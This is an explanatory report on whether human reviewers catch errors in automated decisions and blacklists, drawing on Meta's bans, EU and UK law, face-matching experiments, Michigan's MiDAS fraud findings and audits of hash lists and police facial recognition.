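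A model is less able than a person to answer for a decision. For the No Fly List, Hu suggests that courts could demand a strong justification for relying on big data, or require an appeal based on human intelligence that the listed person can fairly contest, for example by questioning witnesses. Ibrahim's case supports this idea. People can question a model too, but the reason it gives for an earlier decision may be plausible without being the real one, and it has no job or reputation to lose.

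None of this means that a person must decide every appeal, since a court can hold a company liable for what its software does. But someone in the company must have the duty to investigate, the power to correct the record and an obligation to give reasons that others can test. This would be true even if the software rarely made mistakes, because a person falsely labelled a child abuser is owed an answer from someone responsible. That is a moral claim, and a reader who cares only about minimizing errors may reject it. A company could also easily meet the requirement in name only, by having an official sign whatever the software recommends.

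### The case for software

Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items each quarter. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company removed less than 1 per cent of them, and about one removal in ten was a mistake. At those rates, there could be up to 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion items. No workforce could review each one carefully. Software can respond immediately, at any hour, and apply the same standard to everyone. It also spares people from looking at disturbing images all day. If software is also more accurate, requiring a human reviewer means more innocent people will lose their appeals.

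Meta said in March 2026 that, in early tests, its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. The systems also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and they work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online. Meta planned to use fewer outside moderators, but said that people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts.

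People can play a key role without reading every appeal. According to The Next Web, the same plan hands appeals to AI, and Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done this work. Hanson, whose business had nearly a million followers, waited a week before Meta rejected her appeal and ruled out another. The reports don't show whether a person read her appeal.

In July, Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts told The New York Times that the new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the new tools, but it doesn't explain why the users found it so hard to get the bans reversed.

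Suppose staff remove 1,000 items, 100 of them wrongly, close to the error rate Meta reported for all its removals in 2025. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, 13 per cent fewer would be 87. Catching 10 per cent more violations would raise the correct removals from 900 to 990. About 8 per cent of removals would then be wrong, down from 10 per cent. This would be an improvement, but it would still leave 87 wrong removals to appeal.

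The number of mistakes can also fall because a company enforces its rules less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* records that after the company changed its approach, it acted on less content, received fewer appeals and restored less content. The July figures don't fit that explanation, because the new tools were also supposed to catch more violations.

The more serious problem is that average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on appeals. Appeals come from people the system has already ruled against and include its worst mistakes, so a model could do better than staff on ordinary posts and still do worse on these. To find out which handles appeals better, Meta would have to take a random sample of contested bans and give the same user submissions, without the original verdict, to the software and to trained people with enough time to investigate. A more thorough investigation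 would then establish who was right. Meta would also have to report wrongly upheld bans separately from wrongly lifted ones, and grave labels such as child exploitation separately from minor ones.

If the software won that test, accuracy would no longer be a reason to have people decide every appeal. The company would still need people to take responsibility for the system and to hear the cases that users escalate.

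More than 60,000 people have signed *Meta Wrongfully Disabling Accounts with No Human Customer Support*, a petition that calls for explanations of Meta's bans, human review of appeals, and safe standards for automation. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, notes that the group behind the petition, People Over Platforms, offers account-recovery services, so it may have an interest in the campaign. The number of signatures doesn't measure how many bans were wrong. But asking for an explanation is reasonable whether a person or a machine decides the appeal, and better AI could help provide one.

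### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. European regulators say in their guidance that a token check doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

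Article 22 of the GDPR would do little for someone like Martin Hale, the fictional shopper falsely accused of stealing razor blades. People reported him, listed him and asked him to leave, so the decision was not solely automated. The GDPR's separate right to have inaccurate data corrected, which also exists in British law, would help him more, but it doesn't require a person to make the correction.

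In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans, and argued that the decisions were the banks' own. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to the operator of a blacklist whose customers simply follow its alerts, as the car dealer did with TransUnion's alert about Sergio Ramirez. But the ruling concerned a probability score, so applying it to a name match would extend it.

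Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may let software make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. They must tell the people affected, and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, and these could affect a shop that let face-matching software ban customers by itself. For most other decisions, a person now needs to be available only afterwards, so a wrong decision may stand until somebody complains.

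The EU's AI Act covers the design of systems as well as individual decisions. Its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI, understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override it. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces, its user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border control. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. They would protect people more against wrong matches than against wrong entries like Hale's.

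The Act doesn't list ordinary content moderation as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't cover Meta's bans. However, the EU's Digital Services Act bars large platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Constitutional due process binds government agencies but not Meta, and even for agencies, courts weigh the value of an extra safeguard against its cost. Citron argues that this test works badly for software. Hiring an expert to examine a program looks too expensive for one person's hearing, but the expert may find a fault that is causing the same wrong decision in thousands of other cases.

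## Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of the software's mistakes, but they miss many and also reject correct results. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people compare faces or choose between applicants with a computer's advice. These experiments test whether reviewers can spot a wrong match or a biased recommendation, but they reveal less about wrong blacklist entries. The best evidence on false accusations comes from Michigan, which re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings, some made by a computer alone and some with staff involved.

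### Matching strangers' faces

A match reviewer often has to decide whether a photograph shows the person standing in front of them. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers on this task at the Sydney Passport Office. Students came to each officer's desk, and the officer had ten seconds to judge whether a photograph was of the student. The officers rejected 6 per cent of the genuine photographs and accepted 14 per cent of those that showed somebody else.

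The test was easier than real life in some ways, because the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had to choose each impostor's picture from a small group of students. Long-serving officers still did no better than recent recruits, perhaps because passport officers rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong. On a standard face-matching test, the officers averaged 79 per cent, about the same as the general public's 81 per cent.

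Matching faces is harder when software has picked out the ones that look most alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), participants compared a passport photograph with eight candidates that a Cognitec program had selected from more than a million. Half of the lists included the right person. Passport staff who checked such lists in their daily work were wrong about half the time, no better than untrained people. Seven specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, but their employer had selected and trained them more carefully, so the result doesn't show whether selection or training made the difference.

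### How automation bias works

Automation bias can begin as soon as the reviewer sees the software's answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or by another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels were useless as evidence.

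Volunteers wrongly matched the faces of two different people 19 per cent of the time when the pair had no label, 25 per cent when it was labelled "same" and 17 per cent when it was labelled "different". The labels changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them measurably worse at telling faces apart.

Labels from a human had as much influence as labels from a computer, although more volunteers distrusted humans than computers. This matters for the EU's rule that two people must separately confirm a remote face match, because the second check is less useful if the second person can see the first one's verdict.

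Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the software's doesn't remove the problem. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants recorded an answer, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

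The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, still far below what they would have scored by copying its answers. They must have rejected a correct answer from the system on at least 13 pairs in every 100. The published counts imply that when their first answer was wrong and the system's was right, they changed their minds only about half the time.

Participants also tended to follow the system when it was wrong. On the six pairs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by between 31 and 45 per cent after they saw its answer, depending on how long they had viewed the faces. Those who had been guessing switched to the wrong answer on 33 per cent of these pairs, compared with 7 per cent for those who had felt certain. Six errors are too few to measure this precisely. The participants were untrained and could not look at the faces again before answering, whereas a shop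 guard could.

Mistakes are harder to notice when they are rare. In most experiments, half of the pairs of faces show different people, but Mueller, Hancock and colleagues cut the share to 10 per cent in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024). They cite an earlier experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatches at that rate, compared with a quarter when half of the pairs were mismatches.

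Mueller and colleagues gave 110 Londoners the real output of a program that got all 160 pairs right. One group saw a similarity score, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the group without scores was more inclined to answer "match" and was overconfident about the pairs that the program had found hardest. Reviewers who see a score close to the threshold can take more care. Seeing scores would help Facewatch's guards less, because nearly every score they see is at least 99 per cent.

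When the software is rarely wrong, a guard can also make more mistakes by checking its alerts than by confirming them all. Suppose Sainsbury's figure of 99.98 per cent is right, so that 2 alerts in 10,000 show the wrong person, and a guard checks all 10,000 as accurately as the Sydney officers did. The guard would probably catch one or both of the wrong alerts, but would also dismiss about 600 correct ones. A guard who confirmed every alert would make only two mistakes.

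The same guard would be far more useful in the earlier example of a police camera with a long watchlist, where about 17.5 of 26.5 alerts were false. At the Sydney error rates, the guard would catch about 15 of the false alerts and probably dismiss at most one correct alert. Real officers might do worse, because false alerts tend to show people who closely resemble someone on the list. Even so, whether a human check is worthwhile depends heavily on how many of the alerts are false.

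Overriding an alert can also get the reviewer into trouble. A guard who dismisses an alert for a real thief may have to explain the loss to a manager, whereas an innocent customer who is told to leave may never come back to complain. Face-matching experiments hardly reproduce this pressure. Mueller's participants, for example, lost nothing by being wrong.

Reviewers rely on the software more when they are short of time. Hua's participants changed their answers more often when they had two seconds to look than when they had ten. This helped them on average, because the system was usually right and their own hurried answers were worse. Difficulty has a similar effect. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces wore masks. Long shifts are a separate problem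 that breaks may not solve. In *Face matching in a long task*, neither enforced rest nor switching desks kept people accurate.

### Biased recommendations

In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory program (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money, and trained models to predict how well each person would do. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending, and were paid according to how one of the people they chose had performed.

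One group chose without recommendations. Another received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model's advice as readily as the fair model's. Without advice, they had favoured women, but with the generic model's advice they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair model's advice, the gender gap disappeared, but a nationality bias remained.

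Yet even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the overseers chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still reversed the direction of the overseers' gender bias, so EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an earlier account of the project, went too far in reporting that they "largely ignored AI advice". A recommendation that shifts each decision only slightly can still produce a large disparity over thousands of decisions.

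Most participants would also have earned more by following either model, including the biased one, than they did by choosing for themselves. In later interviews, 13 of the professionals said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. A game with small payments can't show how often this happens in a real bank, where the pressure would presumably be greater.

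Earlier research on risk scores also found that people absorb a model's bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises an experiment of the kind that the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran in the late 2010s. Seeing a risk score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the score. But the influence doesn't always last. The same work cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

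Some newer results are more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters with a system that recommends candidates, using a ratio that is higher when women and men are treated more fairly. The recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and recruiters' choices from among them scored 0.791. Recruiters who saw the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves scored even higher. This may be because they could look beyond the list, while the professionals in the European experiment had to choose between two people.

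Better information about the model may help too. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions alone, with an AI's advice, and with advice plus an explanation of the AI's fairness. The explanation made their decisions fairer, whereas a general warning about discrimination had not been enough in the European experiment. But fairer decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, since a reviewer can treat two groups equally while wrongly accusing people in both.

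### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used the MiDAS software to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the software compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, MiDAS spread it evenly over 13 weeks, so someone who had worked for a month and then lost the job could appear to have earned wages while on benefits.

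MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 or 14 days was found guilty of fraud by default. Anyone who ticked "I needed the money" to explain their claim was too, even if they denied giving false information on purpose.

The state later reviewed the findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings the computer made alone and findings it referred to an investigator.

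| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these figures mean that the state reversed about 70 per cent of the findings. The better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier, partial review, in which the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

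The two groups of cases were different, so investigators may not have halved the error rate. The second group involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), whereas many of the computer's findings rested on an unanswered questionnaire. The state's reviewers overturned every finding based on a failure to reply, which would have raised the reversal rate for the computer's findings even if the investigators had added nothing.

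A reversal meant the fraud label was wrong, but it didn't always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud.

It is also unclear how much humans were involved. In the table, the computer acted alone in 64 per cent of cases. Yet the court records that the agency estimated only about 14.8 per cent of its fraud findings might have been fully automated in the plaintiffs' sense. The agency could count a case as having staff involvement if an employee had edited the file, and an employee might only have clicked to record that no reply had arrived. Staff could also decide cases by following the same logic trees (chains of if-then rules) as the software.

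Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows that an examiner's involvement did not mean anyone had judged whether a claimant intended to deceive the state. An examiner reviewed her file and opened a fraud case in May 2014. She did not answer the questionnaire, which she says she had not known about. A year later the agency found her guilty because she had not replied, demanded $7,095 back and added a penalty of $28,380.

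Many of the mistakes were built into the rules, so even a conscientious investigator would have repeated them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15 per cent, reviewers had contacted the claimant and obtained new information.

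Michigan automated these decisions partly to overcome its employees' caution. The court quotes a contractor's recommendation that automation reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. That hesitation had protected people who made honest mistakes, though it may also have let some fraud go unpunished.

### Can a human check make a bad system look acceptable?

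Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that these rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they can't. Officials can win approval for software that would otherwise be unacceptable by promising that a person will check every decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer, who may have had no realistic chance of noticing the error.

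Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any proposed human check works, and get public approval for both before adopting the system. In 2025 he added that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

Some evidence supports the worry about legitimacy. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes research in which adding a human monitor made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. If people would trust an algorithm only with a monitor, the monitored version may still be better than no algorithm. But people's confidence in a supervised system is poor evidence that the supervision works.

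One reply to Green is that human oversight sometimes succeeds. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare workers who corrected bad algorithmic advice. It also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. The article calls for the law to require tests of oversight. Walter (2023) similarly proposes using human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. This is close to Green's remedy, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do when nobody has tested the oversight. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency had made its case, while many existing laws let it operate if someone monitors it.

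A second reply is that approving a system in advance does not help someone it later flags wrongly. Public scrutiny might have stopped Michigan from averaging wages, and would have done more good than asking staff to check each result. But scrutiny could not have established what Cahoo intended. She needed somebody who could hear her explanation and cancel the finding. Green's argument is therefore much stronger against relying on reviewers to make a bad system safe than against giving people a human appeal.

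Responsibility can also get lost after a failure. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement, but claimants waited almost nine years for it, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court gave two agency supervisors immunity from the remaining plaintiffs' claims because no clearly established law had forbidden the procedures used in those plaintiffs' cases. The court did not decide whether the procedures were constitutional.

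Proving that a particular reviewer deferred too much to the software would be even harder. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that one has to know the correct decision to tell whether the reviewer was biased, which is often what the two sides dispute. It concludes that, for now, a court would probably have to rely on expert testimony.

### When review helps

Reviewers add most when they form a judgement without knowing the software's. Hua's participants did this, but many then changed a correct answer. Howard and colleagues suggest that trained examiners could instead decide without seeing the algorithm's result, and that a third party could combine the two. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining independent judgements was more accurate than either the people or the algorithm alone. Having several people grade an illegal image separately follows the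 same principle. It is hard to apply to shop guards, because they learn the software's conclusion from the alert before they make their own judgement.

The choice of reviewer also matters. Some of the Sydney passport officers scored 100 per cent on face-matching tests, while others scored below 70 per cent, and length of service did not predict who would do well. White and colleagues recommend hiring people for their ability to match faces, which an employer can test in minutes.

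New evidence is more useful than closer scrutiny when reviewing a disputed label. Michigan's reviewers reversed hundreds of findings after reaching claimants and learning something new. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of all the agency's decisions that came before them, and the agency says hearings often bring out facts it had never seen.

More time helps most when the reviewer can use it to investigate. In Hua's experiment, viewing a pair of faces for ten seconds instead of two raised final accuracy only from 77.6 to 79.8 per cent. An investigator with an extra hour could call an employer to ask which weeks a claimant had worked.

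Reviewers must also be free to act on what they find. Michigan's logic trees required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant didn't answer a questionnaire, so employees who followed the trees had to record fraud even if they doubted that the claimant had received the questionnaire. Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings there, but they may reach the same results as the software, more slowly, unless they can depart from its rules.

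## How do maintainers and auditors find bad entries before anyone complains?

Without waiting for a complaint, maintainers and auditors can check nominations before accepting them, re-examine entries already on the list, inspect the procedures that produce entries, or make entries lapse after a set time. A false but well-written report, such as the one that put the fictional Martin Hale on a shop's list, can pass the first three checks unless somebody looks for evidence outside the file. Expiry would eventually remove the entry without anyone noticing that it was false.

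### Checks at entry

The Threat Screening Center, which decides who goes on the US terrorist watchlist, handles about 1,200 records a day. It rejected 0.9 per cent of nominations in 2016 (3,300 of 383,900) and 3 per cent in 2022 (7,400 of 244,400).

The Center's check has stopped thousands of nominations each year, but a low rejection rate could mean either that agencies send few bad nominations or that the Center misses most of them. Assuming every rejection in 2016 was right, the Center caught 86 per cent of the bad nominations if 1 per cent of all nominations were unjustified. If 5 per cent were unjustified, it caught only 17 per cent and accepted nearly 16,000 that it should have refused. The rise in rejections by 2022 may likewise have come from a stricter Center or more careless agencies.

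The Center could have a second team review a random sample of accepted and rejected nominations without seeing the first decisions. It could also mix in invented nominations that fall short of the standard and count how many are accepted.

Re-examination has found problems that routine checks missed. In 2007 DOJ OIG, the US Justice Department's inspector general, tested 105 records that were subject to the Center's routine quality review and found errors or inconsistencies in 38 per cent of them. An error could be a wrong date of birth, which can cause a wrong match but doesn't show that the person listed is innocent. In a special project that targeted particular records, by contrast, the Center's reviews generally ensured good data.

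The auditors also discovered that the FBI was bypassing the normal process for international terrorist nominations and entering its own directly into a downstream screening system, so checks at the normal point of entry couldn't catch errors in them. There were also more duplicate records than before, which makes mistakes harder to fix because a maintainer may correct one copy and overlook the other.

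### Three pairs of eyes

Child protection bodies often have several people look at an image before its hash goes on a list. In triple verification, three trained reviewers must agree that the image is illegal. For *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations and found that practice varied widely. One organisation requires three matching votes and hides earlier votes from later reviewers. Another went from three reviewers to two after finding in an internal evaluation that the third added little. A third varies the number with the difficulty of the image, and always requires several reviews for ambiguous material such as images of older teenagers.

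The researchers then ran an experiment with the Dutch National Police. Two reviewers who do this work every day classified 1,000 images and videos that a colleague had already classified, without seeing anyone else's answer. They agreed with each other 89.4 per cent of the time. On another 1,031 files, where they could see earlier votes, they agreed 97.1 per cent of the time.

Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance:

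kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.893 with visible votes and 0.670 without them. The lower figure means the reviewers got about two thirds of the way from chance agreement, an implied 68 per cent or so, to perfect agreement.

Reviewers who saw each other's votes may have agreed more because they copied one another, as the volunteers who saw labels on pairs of faces partly did. One reviewer admitted checking colleagues' answers when in doubt, though another would not follow a vote that could not be defended in court. The two sets also contained different files, which may explain some of the gap in agreement. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that reviewers should see each other's votes.

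When votes were visible, at least one of the three reviewers disagreed on 8.4 per cent of files. A disagreement doesn't show who was wrong, so this figure isn't a false positive rate, although Rottier and colleagues at one point discuss it as if it were. They also couldn't measure how often all three reviewers were wrong together, because they defined the correct answer as whatever three reviewers agreed on.

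Some disagreements came from the images themselves. Reviewers struggled to estimate ages, especially when the picture quality was poor or the person belonged to a different ethnic group. They also disagreed about whether a pose was sexual or innocent, and whether a caption could make a neutral picture illegal.

A third reviewer is very good at catching slips, such as clicking the wrong button, but less good at catching misjudgements in hard cases. Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 lawful images. On 9,900 of them, each reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of voting "illegal" by accident. The other 100 show adults who look so young that each reviewer has an even chance of voting "illegal". If two reviewers must agree, about 1 image gets onto the list by accident, along with about 25 of the hard cases. If three must agree, accidents add almost no images, but about 12 of the hard cases still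 get onto the list.

The rule for split votes matters just as much. At the organisation that hides earlier votes, files on which reviewers disagree stay in a queue and may go to more people. If the organisation keeps asking until three votes match, each hard case has an even chance of being listed. About 50 would then be listed, twice as many as if two reviewers had to agree at the first attempt.

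More reviews also require more people to look at disturbing images, and reviewers are already short of time. One of the Dutch reviewers reported going through 120,000 images in a day, about four a second over eight hours, and had "probably missed something". When unsure, these reviewers tended not to call an image illegal, so they probably leave more illegal images off the list by mistake than they add lawful ones.

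For hash lists, Rottier and colleagues recommend two reviewers, with a third when somebody flags an image as uncertain. They would keep three independent reviews for material that may be used in criminal investigations. Limiting the third review to uncertain images seems sensible, because in the example above nearly all of the third reviewer's value comes from 1 per cent of the images. But this depends on reviewers knowing when they are unsure, and someone who is confidently wrong about an adult's age won't flag the image.

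### Re-examining the whole list

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, shares a list of hashes with technology companies that choose to look for child abuse images. In 2023 it hired Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large businesses, to check every file whose hash is on the list. Concentrix (2024) describes the audit as the first of its kind.

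Nine moderators examined 325,885 videos and 213,037 images, 538,922 files in all, at NCMEC's premises. Each file had two separate reviews against the definition in US federal law. NCMEC trained the moderators to use its systems but gave them no direction once the audit began. They found 59 exceptions, about 1 file in 9,000:

| Reason for the exception | Files |
|---|---|
| Did not meet the federal definition | 50 |
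| Cartoon or anime that did not meet the definition | 5 |
| Damaged video that would not play | 2 |
| Sexual content in which the person's age was unclear | 2 |

NCMEC removed all 59 from the list in less than five business days. None of this required a complaint, which matters because people have little opportunity to complain about a hash list. Someone whose lawful photograph is on it may never learn why a platform deleted the picture.

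This is good evidence that the list contains few obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence about subtle ones, because the moderators worked fast. They made nearly 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks, or about 3,000 each per day if all nine worked every weekday. They spent 40 to 65 per cent of their working week reviewing, so in an eight-hour day they would have had about four to six seconds per file, and most of the files were videos. That is long enough to notice an ordinary holiday photograph, but not to watch a long video or think hard about whether somebody is 17 or 18.

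The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already judged every file to be illegal, and almost all of them were. People who compare faces miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare, and something similar may have happened here. The moderators found only two files in which they couldn't tell a child from an adult, although age was one of the main things the Dutch reviewers disagreed about. NCMEC may list only clear cases, or the moderators may have deferred to its judgement. Concentrix didn't report in its letter how often its two reviewers disagreed, and that figure would help to distinguish these explanations. NCMEC could also have mixed in lawful pictures of young-looking adults and counted how many the moderators picked out.

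An outside auditor can also mistake a correct entry for an error. Dutch courts allow police to treat an image that looks harmless by itself as illegal if it belongs to a series in which at least one image shows explicit abuse. A police reviewer may recognise the series from its background or logo, but an auditor who sees only the single image would call the entry a mistake. (The audit of NCMEC's list applied American law, so the Dutch rule would not have settled those 50 cases.) Maintainers therefore need to record why they listed an image, as well as its label.

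The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain has used a smaller group of more senior people. *Hotline audit*, part of its 2022 annual report, describes an inspection requested by its board and carried out by four independent inspectors, led by Sir Mark Hedley, a retired High Court judge. They checked whether decisions on live web addresses and hashed images were consistent, sampled older decisions, and examined whether the charity's own quality team was testing enough work objectively. They also looked at training, security, staff welfare and the handling of complaints about assessments.

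A judge is a sensible choice because these labels are legal classifications. If all of the charity's assessors misread the law in the same way, they would be unlikely to notice by checking one another's work. But the published summary includes praise for the charity's management and staff, but not the number of images the inspectors checked or how many they thought were wrong. Readers therefore can't compare the results with the American audit or tell whether the next inspection finds an improvement.

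### Checking the procedure

Other auditors look mainly at how an organisation runs its list. Britain's data protection regulator, which ICO notes became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, has been auditing police use of facial recognition. In August 2025, it announced an audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police and said the law requires any use of people's faces to be lawful, fair and proportionate (ICO, 2025). By the following August, it had completed that audit and four others, of the Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester forces.

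The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that the five audits produced 107 recommendations. The forces generally had a documented legal basis for using the technology and took care not to use more data than they needed in live deployments. They did worse on searches of stored photographs. Matters needing urgent attention included senior oversight, staff training, records of where data came from, and checks that the software was accurate and unbiased. Forces also had to make sure they obtained images from appropriate sources and didn't keep them too long.

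According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*, the auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. The forces accepted 93 recommendations in full and 14 in part. Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for searches of stored photographs because it had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who did what.

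Methods like these can reveal that a force has no policy or keeps photographs too long, but they are much less likely to reveal that a particular person on a watchlist did nothing wrong. Hale's entry would do well in such an audit because it has a signed witness statement and an expiry date, and a trained maintainer reviewed it. The auditor would have to ask the pharmacy for its till records to discover the mistake.

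The regulator's action against London's Metropolitan Police in September 2026 illustrates the difference. The ICO found that officers and staff had uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18, to an unapproved platform for sharing intelligence on shoplifting. It criticised the force for sharing the information unlawfully and without safeguards. These failings are serious whether or not the people had stolen anything, so the finding doesn't show how many were innocent.

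Staff can create bad entries by following the rules. An auditor who checked only whether Michigan's staff had followed their instructions might have found excellent compliance, even though the instructions treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The auditor would also have had to ask whether an unanswered questionnaire was good evidence of fraud, and the quickest way to find out would have been to investigate some of the cases.

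Procedural audits are still worth doing, because one bad procedure can produce thousands of bad entries and nobody can check an entry later if its source is missing. But their overall ratings are easy to misread as estimates of how many entries or matches are right. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* covers a sixth audit, of the Metropolitan Police, which produced 29 recommendations. Three were urgent, all about searches of stored photographs, yet the force's use of those searches earned a "reasonable" rating, which means that procedures to support compliance existed but needed improvement.

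Police forces are also supposed to audit 1 per cent of their own facial recognition records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Two forces had audited the correct number and 10 had audited more than required. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 had sent in an incomplete return or none. These figures add up to 43, the number of regional police forces in England and Wales, so only 12 of them had demonstrably done the required checks.

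### Letting entries lapse

Lewis and Sergeant recommend that listings on email blocklists be temporary, and that operators renew them if the reason for listing still exists. If a dentist's office takes over a spammer's old internet address, a temporary listing will expire even if the operator never learns of the change.

Some entries, however, lapse too early, and the operator has to add them again. For email this usually does little harm. Suppose a spammer sends 1,000 messages an hour, his address lapses from the list once a week, and a detector takes half an hour to catch him again. About 500 messages get through each week out of 168,000, or 0.3 per cent. If he can also have the address removed on request, and asks again as soon as it is relisted, it will hardly ever be on the list. An operator that removes addresses on request therefore needs some limit on repeated requests, such as a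 longer wait after each new listing.

Charging for removal might discourage such requests too, but Lewis and Sergeant think it comes close to extortion. It would also give operators a reason to list innocent people. Where removal isn't automatic, they want more than one administrator to be able to do it, so that mistakes can still be corrected when one is on holiday.

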